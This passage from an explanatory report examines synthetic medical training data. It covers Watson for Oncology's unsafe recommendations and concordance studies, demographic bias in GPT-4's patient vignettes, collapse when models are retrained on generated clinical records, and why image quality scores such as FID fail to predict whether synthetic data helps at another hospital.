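According to Norden's slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns of severe or fatal haemorrhage and advises against giving the drug to patients who are bleeding seriously.

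Bevacizumab is a normal treatment for some lung cancers, so the recommendation was dangerous only because the patient was bleeding. The training cases may have included no such patient, or the software may have handled one badly. Either way, a written rule based on the drug's label could have caught the error, just as a rule can catch an impossible blood count.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. The documents do not mention any patient being harmed. IBM told STAT that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year, which included national guidelines for several cancers. It told Fortune (2018) that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation". The documents were a year old by then.

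The hospital also defended the use of invented cases. Training had begun in 2014 with real historical patients, but IBM decided that synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's patients, would work better. Standards of care change quickly, and old records show treatment under old standards. Invented cases can also include treatments that few of the hospital's past patients received.

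This is a good argument for using some invented cases. Records from 2010 cannot teach a model when to use a drug approved in 2015, but a specialist can. But the argument does not explain why one or two specialists were enough, or why nobody calculated how many cases each cancer required. Norden suggested letting statisticians set minimum numbers, or basing the recommendations on standard guidelines and adapting them to each region. STAT could not establish whether IBM did either.

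### Agreement with doctors in other countries

Most published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson's advice agreed with the treatment local doctors chose. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients and counted agreement whenever the doctors' choice was in either Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" category. This definition is generous, because if Watson placed six of ten possible treatments in those categories, a doctor choosing at random would agree with it 60% of the time.

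Even so, the results varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies of Watson from five countries, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. The table gives examples from Asia. The figures for India, Thailand and the first row for China come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, and those for South Korea come from IBM itself. The Beijing result comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, and the Wenzhou result from Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*.

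| Place | Cancer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | Lung | 96.4% |
| India | Colon | 81.0% |
| Thailand | Lung | 91% |
| Thailand | Breast | 76% |
| China | Lung | 96.9% |
| Beijing, China | Advanced lung | 73.3% (121 of 165) |
| Wenzhou, China | Colorectal | 66.9% (117 of 175) |
| Incheon, South Korea | High-risk colon | 73% |
| Incheon, South Korea | Certain stomach cancers | 49% |

Agreement figures for individual cancers can be unreliable. A later Thai study covered 590 patients with nine cancers, some assessed retrospectively and others prospectively. Overall agreement was 81% in the retrospective group and 80% in the prospective group, but for cervical cancer it was 56% and 78%. Each cancer's figure in each group was based on an average of 33 patients, so chance could explain much of that difference.

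Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, the lowest rate in STAT's 2017 investigation, and the hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that includes the hospital's oncology department, said Watson relied too much on American studies and too little on research from Europe and elsewhere.

Several of the reasons for disagreement concern the recommended treatments, not whether the invented patients were believable. A training case for Watson pairs a description of a patient with a recommended treatment. The description of a woman with breast cancer may fit thousands of women in South Korea, but researchers there found that their national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often. In the Chinese studies the main reason was cost, and in Thailand it was often regional guidelines. IBM attributed the 49%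 for stomach cancer to local guidelines and drug availability. Doctors in Taiwan follow American guidelines but often give lower doses to limit side effects.

Rebalancing the invented patients could bring their ages, cancer stages and sexes closer to those of the patients the system is used for, but each case would still be paired with the treatment that a specialist in New York preferred. A doctor reviewing the cases for clinical plausibility would find nothing wrong with them.

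The mix of patients probably also mattered. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that Memorial Sloan Kettering treats a generally affluent population, so its cases leave out the economic and social circumstances of patients in poorer countries. The systematic review found less agreement for older patients, advanced disease and places with limited access to the recommended drugs. Doctors disagree most with one another about treatment after a first therapy has failed, so some of the lower agreement in advanced disease would occur with any adviser.

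High agreement doesn't prove that advice is good either. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. They may have given better care as a result, as the manager of the Watson program at a Thai hospital told STAT, but their agreement isn't evidence of this because they had no independent opinion to compare with Watson's. Norden's slides describe IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

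IBM offered to adapt Watson to local practice, but the Thai hospital's doctors saw little point because they already knew the local treatments they would be entering. A hospital without specialists would benefit more from an adapted version but would have nobody to adapt it.

### Patients written by language models

Language models can write a believable patient in seconds and have learned from far more medical text than two dozen doctors could supply. They also choose the patient's age, sex and race unless the prompt specifies them. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for short descriptions of patients with particular diseases and compared the results with US data on who has each disease. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. For example, sarcoidosis,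 an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans, but nearly all of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black.

Such an exaggeration could pass a check of overall totals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 real patients have a certain disease, 60 of them women and 40 men. A language model writes 1,000 patients with the same number of cases, but makes 95 of them women and 5 of them men:

| | Women | Men |
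|---|---|---|
| All patients, real or generated | 500 | 500 |
| Real patients with the disease | 60 (12%) | 40 (8%) |
| Generated patients with the disease | 95 (19%) | 5 (1%) |

The generated set has the right number of women and of cases, and each of its 1,000 patients might be entirely plausible. But a classifier trained on it would learn that men's risk is 1%, an eighth of the true figure, and could miss the disease in men.

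OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so the result may not apply to current models. Kulinski and colleagues got skin cancer images only of white patients from ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that newer models can still narrow the range of patients when a prompt does not specify race. But the test was small and used images, so it does not establish whether newer models still exaggerate links between disease and race or sex when they write about patients.

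A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking the model for 60 women and 40 men with the disease. This requires reliable figures for each group, which may not exist for a rare disease. The symptoms in each group would also still come from the model, which could give every man the textbook symptoms for women.

Another approach limits what the language model decides. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESL-Bench*, created 100 synthetic people with one to five years of health data each. Language models wrote the personal profiles, the life events and the text of medical examinations. A conventional simulator then calculated daily measurements such as heart rate and sleep according to the equation

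measurement = baseline + carry-over from earlier days + effects of events + noise.

If a person takes up jogging, for example, their resting heart rate gradually falls and their step count rises, and both effects fade after they stop. Fixed limits keep every measurement within the range possible for a human body. Experts reviewed the templates that describe how events affect the measurements, and the researchers compared the distribution of each measurement with published population norms.

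These precautions prevent impossible heart rates but could miss a false link between a disease and sex. This is less serious here because Li and colleagues built the dataset to test how well AI systems answer questions about a long health record, such as which event caused a change. They state that it does not evaluate clinical fidelity. Someone who used the same people to train a disease classifier would need stronger checks.

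### Retraining models on their own records

Watson's cases and GPT-4's vignettes came from people and models that had learned from real medicine. Hospitals now use language models to draft reports and discharge summaries, and developers may later train new models on those documents. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if this cycle repeats.

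In their largest experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. This model, generation 0, produced an equal number of synthetic reports. They then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only those synthetic reports to create generation 1, and repeated the process up to generation 4. Because each generation started from the same original model, any decline must come from the data and not from accumulated training.

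They ran similar experiments on other kinds of medical data:

| Generated material | Real data at the start | Model | Change by generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports, text only | 216,307 reports | GPT-2 | Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 |
| General clinical notes | 790 notes | GPT-2 | Different medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Glaucoma notes | 1,000 notes | Qwen3-8B | Vocabulary rose from 11,195 words to 37,456 |
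| Discharge instructions | 9,464 summaries | GPT-2 medium | Practical advice fell from 7.89 to 1.18 words per 1,000 |
| Reports written from X-rays | 9,781 X-rays with reports | R2GenGPT | Share of reports with unique wording fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |
| X-ray images | 5,534 images | Diffusion model | Share of images showing men rose from 53% to 70% |

In the text-only experiment, mass, nodule and fracture had disappeared from the sampled reports by generation 4. The reports mostly mentioned common conditions such as pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart.

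The glaucoma notes went wrong in a different way. Their vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the growth came from irrelevant words, and terms for the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. A developer who judged variety by counting distinct words would have thought the notes were improving.

Perplexity is a more informative measure. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower perplexity on real text means the model predicts that text better. Perplexity on real clinical notes rose from 17 to 787 over four generations. The models also became more confident on their own generated text, so a test on synthetic notes would have hidden the decline.

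### Why rare findings disappear

A rare finding can disappear by chance even if a generator reproduces frequencies perfectly. Suppose one of 5,000 real reports mentions a certain finding. A set of 5,000 generated reports has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's reports, the chance that the finding has vanished after four generations is about 69%. Once it has vanished, later models have no example to learn it from.

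However, chance cannot explain the losses in the largest experiment. Even a finding in only 0.1% of the 216,307 reports would start with 216 examples, too many to lose so quickly by accident.

The settings used to generate the text probably contributed. He and colleagues set GPT-2's "temperature" to 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. If a model gives one continuation a 90% chance and another 10%, the lower temperature reduces the 10% to about 4%, and the 95% cutoff then removes that continuation. The next generation of the model learns from text in which the rarer continuation never appears at that point.

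Reports written from X-rays were generated with beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so favours stock phrases even more strongly. These settings are common, which makes the experiments relevant to hospitals. But the settings also weaken He and colleagues' conclusion that the decline is intrinsic to training on generated data, because less restrictive ones might preserve more variety. The image experiment is better evidence for a more general problem, because its diffusion model used none of these text settings and the distance between its images and the real X-rays still grew fivefold from generation 1 to generation 4.

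### False reassurance and the pneumothorax results

In the X-ray report experiment, the model always received real images, but each generation after the first learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a critical finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

By then, about 95% of all the reports described a normal X-ray, so the 40.3% is probably a share of all reports. Patients who had a critical finding fared much worse than that figure suggests. The average detection rate for five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. An overall safety score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, or by 55%. (The paper also gives this decline as 70%, which does not fit the scores.)

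This experiment's two results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, seem to contradict each other. Detection among patients who had a pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30%, but the share of all X-rays whose reports were counted as indicating one rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. A model that reported a pneumothorax in 95% of X-rays would be very unlikely to miss it in 70% of the patients who had one.

He and colleagues interpret the rise as hallucination, meaning that the model reported collapsed lungs that were not in the images. Two of their other results make this unlikely. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, and the share of reports describing a normal X-ray was also exactly 95.2%. The count more likely included reports saying there was *no* pneumothorax. Radiologists often rule out the condition explicitly in normal reports, and a model that had converged on one such template would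 repeat the phrase almost every time.

Even the lower detection figure may be too high. A program measured it by searching each report for the name of the condition and ignoring any mention with a negation in the preceding 30 characters. In a common sentence such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", 43 characters separate the "no" from the last condition. The program would miss the negation and, if the patient had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), count the sentence as a correct detection.

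The other experiments affected different findings. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the text-only reports. In the generated images, signs of consolidation, pneumonia and lung opacity became rarer, while effusions and enlarged hearts remained about as common as before.

### Drift towards middle-aged men

The demographic shift occurred in the image experiment, where the share of images showing men rose from 53% to 70% while the range of ages narrowed towards about 60. The generator was unconditional, meaning nobody requested a particular sex, age or disease, so the balance could drift from one generation to the next.

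The size of the drift is uncertain. A synthetic X-ray from an unconditional generator doesn't show a real patient, so a classifier has to estimate sex and age from the image. As the images became blurrier, the classifier may have defaulted to the most common answer. The real patients had an average age of 65 and were slightly more often men, so such guesses would also produce a drift towards middle-aged men. The generator may have produced fewer images of women, or it may have lost the details a classifier uses to recognise them. Either way, the images would be of little use for teaching a model about women.

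He and colleagues also trained disease classifiers on the synthetic images. Training on 5,000 synthetic X-rays instead of 5,000 real ones lowered AUROC on real images by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for effusion and fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement.

Moroianu and colleagues obtained much better results with synthetic X-rays, but they built their generator on a large pretrained image model and trained it on 12 times as many X-rays. The experiment by He and colleagues is closer to bootstrapped augmentation with a small generator.

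### What physicians had to rewrite

Two board-certified physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with four summaries per patient, one from each of four model generations. The physicians did not know which generation had produced each summary. In this part of the study, generation 1 is the model trained on real summaries, so generation 4 follows three rounds of training on synthetic data.

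| Generation | Text changed by the physicians | Generated text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained on real summaries) | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

The physicians had to rewrite more than half of the text even when the model had learned only from real summaries. The model was weak from the start, and a better one might have withstood another round of training. Still, the decline from generation 2 to generation 3 is large, and the two physicians agreed fairly well on how much editing each summary needed.

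He and colleagues conclude that voluntary checking by doctors would fail because a reviewer who is short of time can miss errors in fluent text. Their experiment did not test this, since the physicians were specifically asked to correct the summaries, and they found a great deal to correct. Testing the claim would require giving doctors the same summaries during a normal shift and counting the errors that remained.

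### Real data, filtering and volume

In the main experiments, each generation after the first learned from synthetic records alone. This is an extreme condition, since generated records would normally accumulate alongside the real notes and X-rays that doctors and hospitals continue to produce. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual outside the laboratory, and tested three ways of limiting the damage.

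The first was to replace part of each generation's training data with real records. The text experiments used GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The table shows results at generation 4. Age drift is the average distance, in years, between the age distributions of the generated and real images.

| Real share of training data | Perplexity on real reports | Age drift in images |
|---|---|---|
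| None | 211.5 | 10.30 years |
| 25% | 8.19 | 10.46 years |
| 50% | 6.81 | 8.63 years |
| 75% | 6.21 | 7.64 years |

The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4, so a 25% share of real reports prevented nearly all of the collapse on this measure. But the generated reports still used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 reported for purely synthetic training. A model can therefore still predict real reports well while writing almost the same report for every patient.

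Real images reduced the demographic drift less predictably. A 25% share of real images did not reduce the age drift, and a 75% share removed only about a quarter of it. When half the images were real, the proportion of men was 52.6%, the closest it came to its original level. He and colleagues suggest that real data should make up at least 50 to 75% of the training set, but caution that the threshold may differ elsewhere.

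Filtering made a limited supply of real data more effective. For text, the program kept the 75% of synthetic reports that most resembled real ones. It also favoured unusual real reports, those furthest from the centre of the real data. When real reports made up 25% of the training set, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 and barely changed perplexity. For images, with the same 25% share of real data, filtering improved the quality score by 40%, almost to the level of an unfiltered set that was half real.

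This filter's usefulness may come from its choice of real reports, because unusual real patients could supply some of the variety that the synthetic reports lacked. He and colleagues did not test the filter's two parts separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Adding more synthetic data did not stop the decline. When He and colleagues increased the number of synthetic reports from 5,000 to 25,000 over four generations, perplexity on real reports reached 346.6, compared with 211.5 when the number stayed the same. They conclude that the extra data made the decline worse. However, the 211.5 figure has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference may not be reliable. The larger set also kept slightly more vocabulary, at 84 words compared with 62. For images, five times as many samples improved the quality score by about 10%, but men made up 74.2% of the images with or without the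 increase.

He and colleagues recommend that hospitals require a clinician to approve generated documents for patients, and that developers set a minimum share of verified human-written records whenever they retrain a model. In their mixing experiments, they drew fresh real reports from an untouched archive at every generation. A hospital whose doctors have edited generated drafts for several years may have no recent archive like that. It also cannot enforce a minimum share without labels showing which records, or parts of records, a model wrote.

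## Radiomics and imaging: whether quality scores predict results at another hospital

He and colleagues judged their filtered X-rays partly by an automatic quality score, which improved by 40%. Developers often use such scores to decide whether a synthetic dataset is good enough to train on. The scores can be computed quickly, without doctors or a second hospital, and tools such as *SynthVal* (2026) calculate them for medical images. But a developer who relies on them assumes that samples with better scores will produce a better model for the deployment population.

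### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common score for synthetic images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes every image through Inception, a neural network trained to classify everyday photographs, and gets a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, for each one. It then calculates the average of each feature, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for real images and s for synthetic ones,

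FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the averages. The second compares the spreads, where Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_s)² + (σ_r − σ_s)². A score of zero means the averages and covariances match, and higher scores are worse.

A generator can omit a rare finding and barely worsen its FID. Suppose that 1% of patients have the finding, which raises one feature by 2 units, and that the feature otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. A generator that leaves out these patients but reproduces the others perfectly gets the feature's average and standard deviation wrong by about 0.02 each, and its FID is 0.0008. Another generator includes every kind of patient in the right proportion but makes all images slightly too bright, which raises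 the feature by 0.1. Its FID is 0.01, about 13 times worse.

FID also doesn't depend on labels, so swapping the "melanoma" and "eczema" labels on all the synthetic images would not change the score. Developers can calculate a separate FID for each diagnosis or subgroup, but a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and 20 patients are too few to estimate them. The score is therefore least reliable for the small groups that developers most want to augment.

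Researchers designed these scores for ordinary photographs. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues work in the imaging division of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In *Beyond Fidelity* (2026), they warn that fidelity scores may fail to capture anatomical plausibility, dataset coverage and consistency between subgroups. *RaD* (2024) argues that the usual scores also neglect a need specific to medicine, that of checking whether images from one hospital suit a diagnostic model trained on images from another.

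### Precision, recall and coverage

FID combines realism and variety in one number. Precision, recall and coverage separate them. For these measures, a program draws a neighbourhood around each real sample, reaching as far as its kth-nearest real neighbour in feature space, and does the same among the synthetic samples. It then calculates:

- precision = synthetic samples inside at least one real neighbourhood ÷ all synthetic samples
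- recall = real samples inside at least one synthetic neighbourhood ÷ all real samples
- coverage = real neighbourhoods containing at least one synthetic sample ÷ all real neighbourhoods

Low precision means that many synthetic samples resemble no real one. Low recall or coverage means that the generator leaves out kinds of sample found in the real data. (For classifiers, the same words have other meanings. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is sensitivity.)

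Ibrahim and colleagues used coverage in this sense to compare X-ray generators. This measure counts how many real patients in the dataset have a synthetic lookalike. Unlike effective coverage, it does not account for patients outside the dataset.

Synthetic data can get perfect quality scores without adding any information. Suppose a hospital has records of 20 women over 80 and a program copies each one 99 times. Compared with the originals, the 1,980 copies have a precision, recall and coverage of 100% and an FID of zero, the best possible score.

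Developers can search synthetic images for copies of real ones. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, a study of scans that show bone activity with a radioactive tracer, found no exact replicas among its synthetic images. The closest match between a real and a synthetic scan scored 0.89 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. Such a search protects privacy and catches copying, the crudest failure, but slightly altered versions of the 20 women would pass it and still contain no information about anyone else.

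### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

A third kind of score comes closer to the purpose of augmentation. A developer trains one model on real data and another on synthetic data, then tests both on the same real test set T:

gap = AUROC of the model trained on real data, on T − AUROC of the model trained on synthetic data, on T.

The gap in the Andalusian diabetes study was 0.03 (0.73 − 0.70). A gap this small means synthetic data could replace the real data for this task with little loss.

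Synthetic data that can replace real data may still add nothing when combined with it, though. The 1,980 copies would again get a nearly perfect score, since a model trained on copies of 20 patients learns what it would have learned from the 20 themselves. Synthetic data that trains a much worse model than real data does may still help when a developer combines the two. For example, a classifier trained on RoentGen-v2's X-rays did worse in Boston than one trained on real X-rays, but pretraining on the synthetic X-rays improved the classifier there.

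*RaD* points out that the result also depends on the task. The five Andalusian replicas predicted kidney disease about equally well, although one badly distorted how illness differs between women and men.

Whether a quality score predicts results at another hospital also depends on the test set, T. If T comes from the developer's own hospital, a small gap is weak evidence about performance elsewhere. If T comes from the deployment population, the score becomes a form of external validation, but computing it requires labelled data from that population, which the developer often lacks. Kulynych and colleagues describe this circular dependency.

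Synthetic images can even become less useful for training as they become more realistic. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated large datasets with text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, trained classifiers only on those images, and tested them on real ones. The newer models make more attractive pictures and follow prompts well, but classifiers trained on their images performed worse. Conversely, Ktena and colleagues' skin images improved a classifier even though dermatologists considered half of them undiagnosable.

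### Fifty radiomics datasets

Radiomics is the automated measurement of many features of medical images. Typically, a radiologist or a program outlines a tumour on a scan, and software measures hundreds of properties of the outlined region, such as its volume, roundness, average brightness and texture. A classifier then uses these measurements to predict, for instance, whether the tumour is malignant or how it will respond to treatment.

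The resulting table usually has many columns and few rows. The 2026 review *Radiomics* reports that more than 70% of published studies use existing records from a single centre, often from fewer than 200 patients. Many of the columns also measure nearly the same thing. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* notes that, because of these high correlations, the features a model selects as predictive often do not correspond to any biological marker.

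Small samples make augmentation attractive in radiomics, but radiomic models are unusually sensitive to a change of hospital. The scanner's manufacturer, its settings and the software that reconstructs the image can all alter the measurements of the same tumour. A generator fitted to one hospital's measurements therefore learns the effects of that hospital's scanner as well as the characteristics of its patients.

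García-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality scores predict which synthetic radiomics data will help under such a change. OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* summarises their study, which appeared in *European Radiology*. The researchers applied three generators to 50 public datasets, calculated five quality metrics for the synthetic records, and compared these with the change in a model's performance under simulated external validation.

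The researchers found a moderate correlation between quality and improvement when they pooled the results of all three generators, but the correlation disappeared within each generator. Choosing a generator by its quality scores also gave worse results than training on real data alone. OC Academy does not name the generators or metrics, or give the size of any correlation.

### The ecological fallacy

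The paper's title calls this pattern an ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of assuming that a relationship found across groups also holds within each group. The groups here are the generators. In the following invented example, three generators each make synthetic records for the same three datasets:

| Generator | Quality scores (datasets 1, 2, 3) | Changes in AUROC (datasets 1, 2, 3) | Average change |
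|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.06, −0.03, −0.06 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | −0.02, −0.05, −0.02 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.02, +0.01, −0.02 | −0.01 |

Across all nine results, the correlation between quality score and change in AUROC is 0.53, but within each generator it is exactly zero. Generator A lowers AUROC by the same amount on dataset 1, where it scores 0.5, as on dataset 3, where it scores 0.7. The pooled correlation exists only because generator C has both the highest average score and the smallest average loss. That loss may be smaller for a reason unrelated to what the score measures.

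A hospital that has already chosen generator A therefore learns nothing from its synthetic data scoring 0.7 rather than 0.5. Yet developers commonly require a dataset to reach a minimum quality score before they train on it.

The example also shows that choosing a generator by its quality score can give worse results than no augmentation. A developer who picks the best-scoring generator for each dataset always picks C, and loses 0.01 on average compared with using only real records. The developer can use the score to find the least harmful generator, but not to decide whether to use it.

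The correlation between generators is weak evidence that a quality score can rank new ones. With three generators, chance alone would make the ranking by quality match the ranking by results one time in six.

The lack of correlation within generators is also uncertain. If the observed correlation over 50 datasets is zero, the true one could still lie between about −0.28 and 0.28, at 95% confidence. Small test sets would make a weak relationship even harder to detect. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 60 patients, half of them ill, has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than most of the gains developers hope for. The scores may therefore contain a little information about a dataset's usefulness, but too little to justify approving a dataset on a score alone.

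The validation was simulated, so the study doesn't directly show what would happen at 50 real second hospitals. A simulation can imitate a new scanner more easily than a new clinic's referral habits or treatments. This probably makes results easier to predict from a quality score than they would be in practice.

### What 160 imaging studies measured

This reliance on scores is common in medical imaging as a whole. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and September 2025, that generated new images and measured their effect on a model for diagnosis or clinical follow-up. The review excluded microscope images and programs that convert one kind of scan into another.

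Of the 160 studies, 101 used automatic quality scores and 50 used human readers, including 38 that used both. The other 47 used neither. Studies with automatic scores most often relied on a single measure of similarity, usually FID. Studies with human readers most often had them tell real images from synthetic ones, and many omitted important details of how they ran the test.

The next table shows the median change when researchers added synthetic images to real training data. F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The Dice coefficient measures how well a model outlines an organ or tumour. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

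| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

These are relative changes. A 4% gain takes an AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83, and a 1.2% gain takes a Dice coefficient from 0.80 to 0.81. Training on synthetic images alone lowered Dice by a median of 10.2%, which would take it from 0.80 to 0.72. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest that outlining improves less because the label must match the image exactly, including at the lesion's boundary. A tumour with a blurred edge may still be identifiable, but training on it teaches a model to draw the wrong outline.

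*Synthetic data supports cancer survival model transfer* reports that the colorectal cancer models of Jang, Kwon, Kim and colleagues also generally did worse when trained only on synthetic data than when trained on the hospital's own data. But in many settings, fine-tuning improved both their ranking of patients and their predicted risks.

The median gains from augmentation are encouraging because they come from many diseases and kinds of scan, but they are not estimates of what augmentation would achieve in a typical hospital. More than 80% of the studies gave incomplete information on sample size or statistical uncertainty, so the reviewers could not weight the studies by size or precision. They counted every comparison equally, even when several came from the same study. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an augmentation method that failed.

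The reviewers judged 60 studies (38%) to be at low risk of bias, 67 to raise some concerns and 33 to raise high concern. The weakest area was completeness of data and statistics, where 79 studies raised high concern. The reviewers also questioned whether researchers had kept the generator's training data separate from the validation data. Overlap between the two can inflate results, because the generator may pass details of the test patients to the classifier.

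The 38% figure is uncertain. No validated tool exists for judging bias in this kind of study, so the reviewers made their own. Before discussing their differences, the two assessors gave the same rating only 55% of the time.

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues call for rigorous external validation, but they don't report in the main text how many of the 160 studies carried it out. External validation also isn't among the seven areas in their bias assessment, so a study could receive the best rating without testing its model on patients from another hospital.

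*Radiomics* reports that fewer than 30% of radiomics models have any external validation, and that AUROC often drops by more than 0.15 when researchers test them elsewhere. *Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology* looked at a smaller sample of 11 cancer studies and found external validation in three. AUROC fell by 0.17, 0.21 and 0.30 in three studies that reported both internal and external results.

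Those losses are large compared with the gains from augmentation. If a model starts with an AUROC of 0.80, the median 4% gain adds about 0.03, roughly a fifth of the 0.15 it may lose at another hospital. An improvement measured only at the original hospital could be outweighed by that loss, or could itself be lost if the synthetic samples reinforced local patterns.

### Synthetic coughs

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Medical Audio Classification* (McShannon, Mella and Dietrich, 2026) tested augmentation on 4,963 self-recorded coughs from Coswara, a public COVID-19 dataset. Healthy participants contributed 3,847 of the coughs, and people with a confirmed infection contributed the other 1,116. The researchers converted each three-second recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and trained a neural network to classify the spectrograms.

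They then trained a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model on infected coughs alone. Each model generated 558 synthetic infected coughs, half the number of real ones in the dataset. The classifier started untrained and the generators learned only from this dataset, so the augmentation was bootstrapped and used no outside knowledge.

| Training method | F1 (average of both classes) | AUROC |
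|---|---|---|
| Real coughs only | 0.645 | 0.745 |
| With autoencoder coughs | 0.646 | 0.748 |
| With GAN coughs | 0.609 | 0.726 |
| With diffusion coughs | 0.644 | 0.746 |
| All four models averaged | 0.664 | 0.761 |

None of the three generators improved F1 by more than 0.2%, and the GAN reduced it by 5.6%. McShannon and colleagues suggest that healthy and infected coughs differ only subtly, and that the generators may have reproduced the recordings' dominant patterns and background noise instead of those differences.

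Averaging the predictions of all four models worked better than using any one alone. The researchers attribute this to variety, because models trained on different synthetic coughs may make different mistakes that partly cancel out. But averaging neural networks often helps even when they all learn from the same real data. The study does not include an average of four models trained on real coughs, so it cannot show that the synthetic coughs contributed to the improvement.

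All these differences are small given how little test data there was. The test set was a random 15% of the recordings, or about 744 coughs, 167 of them from infected people. At that size, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they describe their results as preliminary.

The test set contained only real coughs, but they came from the same web application as the training data, so this is another study that doesn't test whether augmentation helps at a new site. Its result still gives reason not to expect the review's median F1 gain of 5.5% in every kind of medical data. McShannon and colleagues propose pretraining on synthetic coughs instead, which is also how synthetic X-rays worked best.

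### A statistical test for synthetic mammograms

Better scores might predict usefulness even if existing ones fail to. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports on a new tool from Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and colleagues at four American universities. The tool, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by properties such as how many separate pieces and holes they have.

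Topology could capture differences that average features miss. For example, a topological description distinguishes two mammograms with the same average brightness and similar texture if the dense tissue forms a connected network in one and isolated patches in the other.

Gel and colleagues designed the tool for clinical trials of imaging devices. A manufacturer must test a new scanner on patients to get it approved, which can take years. The FDA is exploring whether synthetic images could replace some of those patients. Gel wants trials that use synthetic images to lead to the same conclusions as trials with real patients. The team compared synthetic mammograms with data from real patients at different radiation doses, and is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the tool.

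Checking that synthetic images lead to the same conclusion as real ones is better than checking that they look similar, because it ties the check to a purpose. But that purpose is evaluating a device, and mammograms that pass might still not improve a classifier trained on them. The article reports no formal guarantee, such as a maximum rate at which the tool approves faulty images, and no assumptions under which one would hold.

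Any method that compares synthetic images with real ones needs enough real images, and they must represent the population in question. For example, if a tenth of women over 80 show a particular sign, a reference set of 20 such women may still contain no case of it. Synthetic images without the sign would then match the reference set in that respect. Having fewer real images also makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely, so that finding alone cannot establish that the two sets are equivalent.

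The tool's generality is useful but also calls for caution. The researchers have already applied it to synthetic images of wood, fabric and metal, so it evidently doesn't rely on medical knowledge. It could therefore miss the error in a mammogram that has realistic tissue structure but shows a tumour where one would never grow.

### Testing at other hospitals

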